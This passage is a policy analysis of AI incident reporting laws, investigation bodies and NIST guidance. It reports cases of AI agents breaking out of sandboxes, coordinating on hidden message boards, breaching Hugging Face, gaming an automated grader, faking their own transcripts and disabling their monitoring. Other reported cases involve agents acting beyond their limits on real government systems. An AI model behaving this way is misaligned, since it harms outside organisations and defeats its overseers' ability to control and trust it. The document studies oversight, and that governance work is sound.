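Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill in July that would give DHS much stronger powers. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require covered companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems and to report serious incidents to DHS within 15 days. DHS could subpoena witnesses and documents and investigate abroad where the law allowed it.

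After an incident, DHS could order a proportionate response, from suspending one user's account to shutting the system down. Defying the order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. The company could ask DHS to reconsider but would have to obey in the meantime. A mistaken shutdown would also hurt deployers that had done nothing wrong. For that reason, the company would have to warn its customers, and DHS would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules.

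The bill covers four kinds of incident:

- An AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful shutdown instruction.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended, for instance by changing its safety restrictions without permission.

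Near misses would often qualify, because only one of these requires actual harm. Neither investigation board could readily have examined the case of the laboratory agent that used a staff password to switch off its monitoring. That case would fit well here if the agent was doing ordinary work on a model the company also sold.

But the bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its faults. The Hugging Face breach began in an internal evaluation that, in OpenAI's words, "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises the possibility that the bill would not cover the breach, both because of this exclusion and because the bill applies to systems that companies offer to others, and the model was unreleased.

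DHS could answer that the test ended once the agents were attacking a real company. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. But it does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the evaluation was still running. The gap may exist because the bill was drafted before the attack became public. *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026) reports that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The sponsors cited the breach as an example of the danger when they announced the bill on 23 July. A sensible amendment would exclude only what an agent does inside a test, so that the bill still covers what it does to anyone outside.

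### The FRONTIER Act

The main rival bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would give the job to the Commerce Department. It would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. Its definition of these incidents resembles California's, but it doesn't require that theft of weights or loss of control injure someone. It also has no general exclusion for testing. The Hugging Face breach would probably count as loss of control, which the bill does not define.

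After an incident, a new under secretary for AI security could require the largest developers to obtain a special assessment from an "independent verification organisation", a private assessor that the government licenses. The developer would have to give the assessor unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The assessor would recommend corrections, and the developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or would do about them. Seven days later, the assessor would give an opinion on whether this response was enough.

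This procedure could establish a cause, but it would not make every correction compulsory. The secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict a model only on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill ties to incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final one 90, with renewals. The order would describe any corrective action that could remove the danger, giving the company a strong reason to take it. But if a fault might do only $100 million of damage, the developer could reject the assessor's advice and Commerce could not use the emergency power.

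If Congress passed both bills unchanged, DHS could have less authority than its supporters expect. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for the federal government to limit a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly referred to it. The AI Kill Switch Act does not, so a developer could challenge a DHS shutdown order based on such a risk.

The FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for incident reporting, which could override the reporting duties in California and New York. In November Trahan proposed letting states keep laws that protect people better than the federal one, but Broadband Breakfast reported that no bill text had followed. As of 26 November, the Kill Switch Act was still in committee, and Lieu wanted it passed before this Congress ended in January.

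Senators have discussed a third approach, which would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test their products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of 7 October would require developers to give testers and auditors the access they need to investigate serious incidents. Senators Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim have introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, which PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* presents as part of a push for stronger federal oversight. Warner had already proposed the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of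 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) in July to improve tracking of AI security and safety incidents.

Any of these would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. He said in September that existing powers were adequate, which Reuters took to mean he probably would not sign new rules.

### Which duties reach deployers

| Law or proposal | Who must report | To whom | Duty on deployers |
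|---|---|---|---|
| Ortega's regime | Developers of publicly released frontier models | A government agency | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | System's provider | National authority | Tell the provider, then the authority |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Model's provider | AI Office | None |
| California | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | None |
| New York, from January 2027 | Frontier developers | Department of Financial Services | None |
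| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies that offer a covered system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it | DHS | Only on those that meet the same test |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers | Commerce Department | None; states may regulate deployers |

Only the EU's high-risk rules require ordinary deployers to report. The Kill Switch Act can cover companies that build products on somebody else's model, but its revenue test would exclude nearly all of them. A retailer or hospital that uses an agent in its own work would not have to report under any of the American laws or bills in the table.

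Focusing on developers keeps the number of regulated companies small and puts the burden on those that can change the model. But a developer often cannot tell that a customer's agent has done something wrong. Ortega recognises this and suggests a way for consumers and downstream companies to report incidents too. The proposed Stop Rogue AI Act would offer deployers guidance. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), it would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency, to show organisations how to track their agents and monitor what they do. A deployer that followed the guidance would at least have better records when something went wrong.

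### Whether firms would tell a regulator less

The main objection to letting one agency both investigate incidents and order changes is that this would discourage candour, as legal liability does. An engineer who knew that a test environment was weak would be less likely to admit it to an agency that could fine her employer $20 million a day or take its main product off the market.

Supporters can reply that a regulator does not depend on goodwill. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, DHS could subpoena the engineer's messages, and it would have to consider voluntary disclosure of a violation when setting a fine. The bill that gives developers seven days to report dangerous activity to Commerce would also penalise silence, with penalties of up to $2 million per violation and each further day treated as a separate offence, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act*. Capitol Releases adds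 that a developer could file an incomplete first report in good faith and supplement it later, so it could meet the deadline without guessing at the cause.

That is a good reply when the evidence is a document or a log. It works less well for what people remember or suspect but never wrote down, because a subpoena can't make an engineer volunteer information the regulator didn't think to ask about.

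Confidentiality might encourage companies to say more, but other developers and deployers might then never learn enough about an incident to check their own systems for the same fault. The Kill Switch Act would exempt the non-public information that companies submit from freedom-of-information laws. The FRONTIER Act would have Commerce give Congress an annual summary of incidents without naming the companies. Commerce would publish its final emergency orders, with redactions, but neither bill provides for the detailed public account that an accident board would normally produce.

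Penalties for failing to report also do nothing about incidents a company has not noticed. Under both House bills and Ortega's scheme, the deadline starts when the company learns of the event, so OpenAI would not have missed a deadline by discovering the Hugging Face and Australian breaches late. Fining companies for not reporting what they know, without also requiring them to monitor their agents, would give them a reason to look less closely. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by requiring large developers to publish and follow a plan for identifying critical incidents. Ortega does not specify how actively developers should look for incidents.

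## The case for developers investigating with invited outside reviewers

An agency that learned of an AI breach through one of these reporting laws would have to ask the developer for almost everything else it needed. The developer holds the weights and usually the most revealing logs, employs the people who trained the model, and can switch the model off. The developer could therefore investigate its own incidents and invite outside researchers to check the work without waiting for Congress to create a new agency.

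The best argument for having developers investigate with invited outside reviewers is speed. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach, the company's monitoring software flagged unusual activity in its research systems at 12:03 UTC on 19 July 2026. Staff began stopping the test responsible about five and a half hours later. In the first hours of 20 July, they removed 22 administrator accounts that AI agents had created. By 23 July, they had shut down almost every job that used the main model's family and locked away the weights. An outside body would first have had to find out which jobs to stop.

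The public also got an explanation quickly. OpenAI and outside reviewers published separate reports on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended, whereas the NTSB aims to finish a case in 12 to 24 months. But the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI had several chances to stop them before that.

### The warnings before the breach

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the limits of its models' abilities. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have kept it off the open internet and away from the other agents. But all the agents could fetch software from a shared internal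 store, which they found ways to misuse.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | During training, agents leave requests for missing files in the store, and other agents find them |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the store; around this time an internal team notices the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advise that they need not stop it |
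| 4–5 July | Agent activity crashes the store; staff discover that agents had gained administrator control and take it offline |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume with a rebuilt store |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents did it |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
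| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described the weeks before 8 July as a series of signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The alert of 27 June was probably the best chance to act. Staff who followed it up found that agents were using the store to exchange messages and move around the network. Yet when the store crashed a week later, OpenAI says, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or what it meant. Their staff blocked the flaws they had found, told the software's maker about the main one, and let the tests restart, and the agents had a new board running the next day.

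An accident investigator would want to know why the on-call staff let the run continue and whom they told. OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have triggered a faster response, but it limited its report to technical lessons and said it was reviewing its response procedures separately.

Hugging Face, meanwhile, was investigating the breach of its own systems. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face's staff reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but could not tell which model was behind them. The guardrails on commercial models could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the staff ran a Chinese open-weight model on their own hardware to help with the investigation,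 according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

OpenAI, the developer, and Hugging Face, the victim, worked out what had happened by comparing notes, and both companies' records were essential. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack, and its investigators had come across the name of an OpenAI server.

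### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms in detail. The reviewers could examine events between 26 June and 13 July, a period OpenAI chose, and answer seven questions. These covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they cooperated, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself contributed.

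The agreement excluded from the review the May message boards, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response, and its plans to prevent a repeat. The reviewers took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could redact any non-public information. In return, the reviewers could always describe their scope and terms, and could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important. They wrote that it had not, except where noted in the text.

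According to The Decoder, METR had proposed a broader investigation in which independent researchers would also examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes. METR thought this could take weeks or months, so it suggested narrower early investigations to get the basic facts out. OpenAI agreed to a narrower investigation and kept the root-cause analysis of the models' training in-house.

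The original plan was for two days on site. The reviewers began with about 80 transcripts, each a log of one agent's actions and written reasoning, and later received about 200 more. The full record of the message board arrived late on the last day. The reviewers told OpenAI that they could not draw confident conclusions, and OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August.

On that second visit, the reviewers tested whether OpenAI's selection was complete. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the reviewers could match only three of those to an agent in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then assembled a much wider set using a simple search that the reviewers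 could understand and check. The reviewers returned on 15 and 16 August and traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that produced them. With about 1,300 transcripts, they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

This exchange is the best evidence that invited review can work. Outside reviewers found a large gap in OpenAI's evidence, and OpenAI confirmed the gap with its own test and then filled it. But OpenAI didn't have to fill it. On 3 August the reviewers had let it choose between supplying broader data and publishing sooner with the limitations stated, and it had chosen to publish sooner. A report based on the first two visits would have missed one of the main findings, that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

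### What the reviewers found

About 1,200 agents used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The research model powered roughly 95% of the agents involved. Many of them had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they began looking for a general way to fool the automated scorer. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing but give the others useful information.

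Once the attack on Hugging Face was under way, more than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours soon joined in, even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues searched for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

At least 96 transcripts contained faked records of what an agent had done. The fakes the reviewers spotted were small, obvious tests of the technique. The reviewers found no case of an agent erasing earlier entries, but they could not rule it out because a successful deletion might leave no trace.

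The reviewers could not read all the transcripts themselves because most were extremely long, often running to millions of tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes). They had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of credits. OpenAI lifted the cyber restrictions that at first interfered with this work, help that Hugging Face's staff had lacked in July.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had carried out the attack. It made mistakes that the reviewers did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the outlook of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. The reviewers saw no evidence that it had lied to them but were not confident they would have noticed. They also could not run the research model to test its behavior in other conditions, because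 OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. Their counts of agents and messages are probably close to right, but their description of why the agents acted as they did relies more on GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries and deserves more caution.

### Two explanations of the motive

OpenAI says the agents attacked Hugging Face to cheat on their tasks by finding or stealing the solutions. Fortune (2026) gave a similar explanation after Hugging Face published its own technical account.

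Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Within hours of starting the board, agents discovered how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. Many did not want to submit it because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained improperly. As far as the reviewers could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have passed the test without attacking anyone.

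The motive matters for prevention. If the agents broke in to get answers, keeping answers out of their reach would remove much of the reason to do so. If they already had the answers and wanted to deceive the scorer, hiding the answers better would change little, and OpenAI would need to find out what in training had made its models so determined to get past a grader. OpenAI's plan may cover both possibilities, because it includes tighter security and training against behaviour that exploits graders. Still, anyone else trying to prevent a similar attack would set different priorities depending on which of the two published accounts they relied on.

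Nobody had the job of reconciling them. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was outside their scope, so some of the claims most favourable to OpenAI have no outside confirmation. The company says that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when the models run with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. It also says that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

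OpenAI calls the breach an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, unusually persistent models, and messages from other agents that led them astray. But several of its researchers told the reviewers that these models had generally tended to improvise message boards since at least May. The agreement also excluded the question of whether the July attack was part of a broader pattern.

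### Anthropic's explanation of its own incidents

Anthropic has also disclosed a series of unintended actions by models it was testing. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. Between May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

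*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, reports that Anthropic blamed its incidents mainly on operational failures and on faults in the harness, the software that runs a model during a test. Because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, test machines were connected to the live internet while the models were told they were in an offline simulation.

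This explanation puts more of the cause in the test set-up than OpenAI's does. It is plausible when a model attacks a real company because it has good reason to think the company is simulated. It seems less complete for the visa applications, because a broken practice page does not explain why the model went looking for the real form.

An outside team could test the explanation by running several models in the same faulty set-up. If nearly all of them filed the form, the set-up would be the more likely cause. If only one did, correcting the set-up would leave a fault in that model that could affect later users. Anthropic has a commercial reason to prefer blaming the set-up, since a network setting is much cheaper to correct than a model, but that explanation could still be right. Neither Hoefer nor TechRadar mentions outside reviewers with the kind of access that METR and Redwood had at OpenAI.

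### The federal system of October 2026

The Trump administration has so far built on the companies' own investigations. In late September the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It commits them to "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. On 4 October President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general.)

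After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the force demanded that developers report any incident with their models immediately and promptly repair the damage, according to Hoefer. At its first formal meeting a few days later, it assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to work out how companies should notify federal officials of hacks and other incidents.

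This demand probably had no legal force. On 17 October Clayton still described mandatory reporting as something the task force was considering, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force's 120-day deadline for making recommendations falls at the start of February 2027.

Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, has said that the government will not simply wait for companies to report that they have done their work. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* describes his suggestion that independent auditors report to company boards while officials remain able to verify compliance and pursue enforcement. Companies and the auditors they hire would still do the work, but under a regulator's oversight.

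On 16 October NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary "key practices" for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out their definitions. A control incident requires "significant uninstructed actions" by one or more agents that compromise their operator's oversight or its limits, explicit or implicit. A near miss must have created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

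An event can be a control incident even if it harms nobody outside the developer. The laboratory agent's use of a staff password to switch off its monitoring would clearly count, though it fell outside both investigation-board bills. The Hugging Face breach would be a control incident at OpenAI and an ordinary cybersecurity incident at Hugging Face.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. If a refund agent leaked addresses because a customer had hidden instructions in a complaint, that would not be a control incident. The Hugging Face case is harder to classify, because many agents joined the breach after reading messages from other agents. If a hostile agent can count as an "adversarial source", some of the 700 agents arguably acted on instructions. The breach as a whole would still qualify as a control incident, since nobody had told the first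 agents to start it.

The guidance covers an incident from preparation to reporting. The table compares some of its steps with what OpenAI did before the guidance existed. The descriptions of those steps come from National Law Review and The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

| Stage | What the guidance asks for | OpenAI in June and July |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Give agents only the access a task needs; have outside auditors assess the controls | Many agents shared one set of credentials for the software store |
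| Detect | Define each agent's limits; plant decoys that reveal agents outside them | An alert on 27 June led staff to the message board |
| Respond | Have shutdown policies ready; preserve weights and test environments | Staff let the June run continue; on 5 July they preserved the store's data |
| Recover | Check that monitoring, logging and shutdown work before a restart; get senior leaders' approval of the risk | Tests resumed two days after staff took the store offline; the leaders of incident response did not know about the message board |
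| Report | Share control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA; tell the public as early as feasible | OpenAI told the software's maker about a flaw on 6 July and told the public about the breach on 21 July |

Hoefer notes that the guidance also calls for tamper-resistant logs, root-cause analysis and after-action reports. Faked transcript entries are a good reason to make logs tamper-resistant.

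Under these definitions, OpenAI already had a control incident on 26 June, when agents gained administrator control of the store. OpenAI reported the software flaw to the company that could repair it, as good security practice requires. A report to NIST about the agents' behaviour could have reached the government days before the attack on Hugging Face. It would have helped only if someone in government had understood it and persuaded OpenAI to delay the restart.

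NIST's May 2026 workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, distinguish continuously sharing safety knowledge from formally notifying a designated authority. Under the October guidance, companies should meet any legal duty to notify, including cybersecurity reports to CISA, and share other information voluntarily.

GovAI, a think tank that studies AI governance, has recommended that reporting regimes cover near misses and encourage early, candid reports, according to Hoefer. The October guidance covers near misses, but candid reports are harder to get because a company worried about lawsuits can send NIST a vague report or none.

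### Firms that invite nobody, and deployers without a team

OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood after Hugging Face had made the attack public and OpenAI had admitted its part. A developer that discovers a breach nobody else has noticed faces much less pressure to invite anyone. Wijk and colleagues examined one incident, while TechRadar counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, about half of which affected an outside party. The TechRadar writer's own tally is over 80, but he sells security services and does not list the cases.

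Deployers are worse placed than developers because they may not have the records that matter, whereas a developer can at least choose to open its own. Hugging Face, a technology company with skilled security staff, reconstructed the attack event by event and still needed OpenAI to identify the model. TechRadar says the October guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test agents, which leaves out most of the victims. It advises them to keep the logs that their own systems create, such as sign-in and cloud records, because an agent cannot write those itself and its vendor does not control them.

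According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST held a workshop on the wider problem in May with more than 400 participants and plans to update its general incident-response guidance. The update may include a separate part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. That part could cover the retailer's wrong refund, which did not involve an attack.

ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants also wanted stronger contract terms on who must notify whom after an incident and what each vendor is responsible for. A large bank might be able to negotiate a right to see the developer's logs, but the retailer will probably have to accept its vendor's standard contract. No developer is likely to invite METR in for a week to investigate an incident as small as one involving a $180 coffee machine.

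## Whether one body could handle the number of incidents

A public board might not investigate the coffee machine either, because it would have a fixed budget and thousands of deployers could each have several incidents of that size every year. If it tried to examine them all, it could fall years behind, but if it examined very few, it might miss a fault that was about to cause serious harm.

### The capacity of two existing boards

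The NTSB had 416 employees on 30 September 2025 and an annual budget of $145 million, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). Each year it takes on more than 1,300 new accidents and incidents in the United States and helps with about 450 abroad. Congress has told it to employ 445 people. It may have trouble reaching that number, because about a quarter of its staff could retire within a year, according to its *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*.

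Most of the aviation office's cases are small. These mostly involve private or training flights, and a single investigator often handles one. In the year to 30 September 2025, the office issued 1,182 reports that only determined a probable cause and six that identified wider safety issues. Those six led to 44 recommendations. The office had the equivalent of 118 full-time staff, so it produced about ten reports per employee. Each report takes somewhat more staff time than this ratio suggests, since engineers and laboratory staff in other offices also contribute.

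The aviation journalist Ryan Ewing reported in spring 2025 that the NTSB had almost 1,250 active investigations in the United States. If it opens about 1,300 new ones each year and the number of open cases is steady, the average case takes a little under a year. Major cases take longer. The NTSB took 17 months to publish its report on the Alaska Airlines flight that lost a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, in January 2024, and 27 months to publish its report on a 2023 air-ambulance crash in Nevada. The agency wrote in its performance plan, *FY 2025* (2025), that doing more with fewer resources was straining its ability to finish on time.

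The NTSB can investigate every civil aviation accident because there are few enough of them. Police record millions of road crashes a year, and the NTSB's highway office, with 33 full-time staff, investigates only a small share. The agency also selects among rail and marine accidents. Deployers' AI incidents will probably be closer in number to road crashes than to air accidents, so an AI board would need a rule from the start for choosing which ones to investigate.

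The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) may be a better guide to what Congress would pay for. It investigates explosions, fires and toxic releases, and like the NTSB it can make recommendations but cannot regulate. Federal rules on chemical disasters cover thousands of industrial facilities, according to SEJ's *Federal Chemical Safety Board Sends Warning on Trump Disaster Policy*. In the 2025 fiscal year, the CSB had 42 staff and $14.4 million, according to its *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Companies reported 120 incidents to it that year, and it opened six investigations. It also published four final reports, each of which took 365 to 465 days.

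At the end of that year the CSB had eight investigations under way and no backlog. It had cleared a long-standing backlog, which included cases from 2016, only in December 2023. It also keeps its caseload manageable by not investigating some serious incidents. In January 2025 it began publishing summaries of incidents that it lacked the resources to attend. The first three volumes cover 81 incidents, which together killed 14 people and caused more than $3.5 billion in damage.

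A small board's funding is also easy to cut. The CSB's *Budget Request FY 2027* records that the president wants to eliminate the board's funding. This is the administration's sixth attempt since 2017, according to Safety+Health, and Congress has never agreed to eliminate it. But a House subcommittee approved a cut of more than 41%, to about $8.2 million.

On 26 May 2026, a storage tank failed at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, killing 11 workers. The CSB had two of its five board members at the time, and President Trump had chosen not to fill the other seats, according to OPB (2026). The Longview investigation was still open in September, when the CSB published its final report on a 2025 explosion at a Shell plant, according to Chemical Processing's *CSB Finds Engineering, HMI Issues in Shell Furnace Explosion*.

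The ROOT CAUSE Act would put its investigation board inside CISA, which is short of staff. Starks (2026) reports in *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce* that around 1,000 employees have left the agency during Trump's second term. That is more than twice the NTSB's entire staff. CISA is trying to hire hundreds of people while its latest budget plan calls for further cuts. The board would compete with the rest of the agency for the same security specialists.

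### Counting AI incidents

AI has no equivalent of the NTSB's official census of air accidents. The best-known public count is the AI Incident Database, which launched in November 2020. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) reports that it held more than 300 incidents two years later. By May 2025 it held at least 962, the number analysed in *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, 2025). If that was close to the full total, editors had been adding roughly 260 a year, about a fifth of the number of new domestic cases the NTSB takes on each year.

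One board could handle 260 cases a year, but that figure is a poor measure of how often AI goes wrong. Most entries come from press stories, so the database would probably miss a refund agent that overpaid customers for months without anyone noticing. It also includes any alleged harm involving an AI system, such as a facial recognition error that doesn't involve a frontier model. The 962 incidents came with 4,743 reports, so counting reports instead of incidents would make the total about five times too high.

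The OECD runs a monitor that automatically collects AI incidents from news articles. It can cover more outlets than human editors, but it misses incidents that journalists do not hear about. Its software has to group articles that describe the same event, and it could record two differently worded accounts of one breach as separate entries.

Official reporting schemes cannot yet provide a better number. New York's scheme and the EU's scheme for high-risk systems have not started, and California's covers only developers and a few kinds of incident. Overlapping schemes may also count an event twice, for example if OpenAI and Hugging Face each reported the same breach to a different agency.

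If only developers had to report, the caseload might be quite small. TechRadar counted roughly 30 disclosed accounts between July and October, which is about 90 a year. A board the size of the CSB could read all of those and investigate several. But the number depends on how hard developers look. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations after OpenAI disclosed its breach. Anthropic found three incidents, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. That is about one incident for every 35,000 transcripts, and a developer that ran no such search might have reported none.

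Press coverage is also a poor way to choose which incidents to investigate. Richards accepts that the AI Incident Database has fallen short of its original purpose of helping people prevent repeated failures, as aviation databases do. The study found the database more useful as a record of how developers, deployers, victims and lawmakers interact after an AI system does harm. The study focused on incidents that had drawn a public response, and found that the controversial ones were valuable evidence of whom people expect to respond and how. Such a case could show an investigator why the public blamed the deployer, for example, without showing whether the model was at fault.

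### Many reports of one fault

A board would not have to treat every report as a new case. McGregor and colleagues proposed sorting the database's entries into three categories:

- An incident is an alleged harm or near harm that involves an AI system.
- An issue is an alleged harm that has not yet happened or that nobody has yet detected.
- A variant is an event with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI systems as a known incident.

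They give the example of a facial recognition system that keeps misidentifying people at a checkpoint. Editors would create one incident for the first known error and file the later ones under it as numbered variants, so they don't have to classify each one from scratch. Editors could treat the retailer's refunds the same way. The refund for the coffee machine would be the incident, and every later refund that went out because the model misread a date would be a variant. If an employee noticed the ambiguous date format before the agent had paid anyone, she could report it as an issue.

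Nobody can identify a variant without knowing the cause, which a new report seldom gives. The wrong refund had three possible causes, each of which would have produced the same payment record. If a second retailer reported that its agent was also paying late claims, the officer reading the report could not tell whether the two cases had the same cause. The board might never notice a new fault if she wrongly grouped them, and two teams would investigate the same fault if she wrongly separated them. She could group reports provisionally by model version, tools and type of error, and the investigators could move them later. The board would also have to decide whether two agents that share only a model count as the same system.

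Aviation investigators sometimes recognise a pattern only after they have closed the cases. In several investigations of landing-gear problems on Cessna 210 aircraft, NTSB investigators found that one hydraulic part could develop fatigue cracks. Staff later reviewed these completed investigations, and in September 2025 the agency sent recommendations to the FAA and the manufacturer. It could do so because investigators had looked into each small accident at the time. An AI board that filed most reports without investigating them would have much less evidence to review later.

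### How many staff a board would need

The number of staff a board needs depends heavily on how many reports share a cause. The calculation below uses illustrative numbers because nobody has measured most of the real ones.

Suppose 10,000 deployers each report two incidents a year, and an officer spends two hours reading each report and grouping it with similar ones. This triage of 20,000 reports would take 40,000 hours a year. If one person works 1,600 hours a year, the board would need 25 people for triage alone.

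The two existing boards give some idea of how much staff time the investigations might take. A fault in one deployer's set-up, such as the retailer's old holiday policy, might take a tenth of a staff-year, like a small NTSB aviation case. A fault in a widely used model would need something more like a CSB investigation. The CSB published 22 reports in three years, which at its present staffing comes to about six staff-years per report, counting all staff, including administrators.

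Suppose also that a fault in a shared model leads to 500 reports, and a fault in one deployer's set-up leads to four, because the agent repeats its mistake until somebody corrects it.

| | Shared models cause 90% of incidents | Deployers' set-ups cause 90% of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Reports caused by shared models | 18,000 | 2,000 |
| Reports caused by deployers' set-ups | 2,000 | 18,000 |
| Distinct faults in shared models | 36 | 4 |
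| Distinct faults in set-ups | 500 | 4,500 |
| Staff for triage | 25 | 25 |
| Staff to investigate shared models | 216 | 24 |
| Staff to investigate set-ups | 50 | 450 |
| **Total staff** | **291** | **499** |

The board would need about 70% as many staff as the NTSB has now if shared models caused most incidents, and about 20% more than the NTSB if deployers' set-ups did. The NTSB and the CSB both cost roughly $345,000 per employee, so the board would cost about $100 million a year in the first case and $172 million in the second. Congress could afford either, but it has given the CSB little money. An AI board with 42 staff would use 25 for triage, and the other 17 could complete about three investigations of shared models a year.

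A single board could save a lot of work by leaving set-up faults to the deployers. If shared models caused 90% of incidents, it would need 241 people and could still explain 90% of the reports. If deployers' set-ups caused 90%, it would need only 49 people but would leave most incidents unexplained.

The six staff-years for a shared fault are probably the least certain figure, because investigators can rerun a model much more easily than a chemical plant. If two were enough, the first total would fall by half to 147, but the second would fall only slightly, to 483, because the 4,500 separate set-up faults account for nearly all of it.

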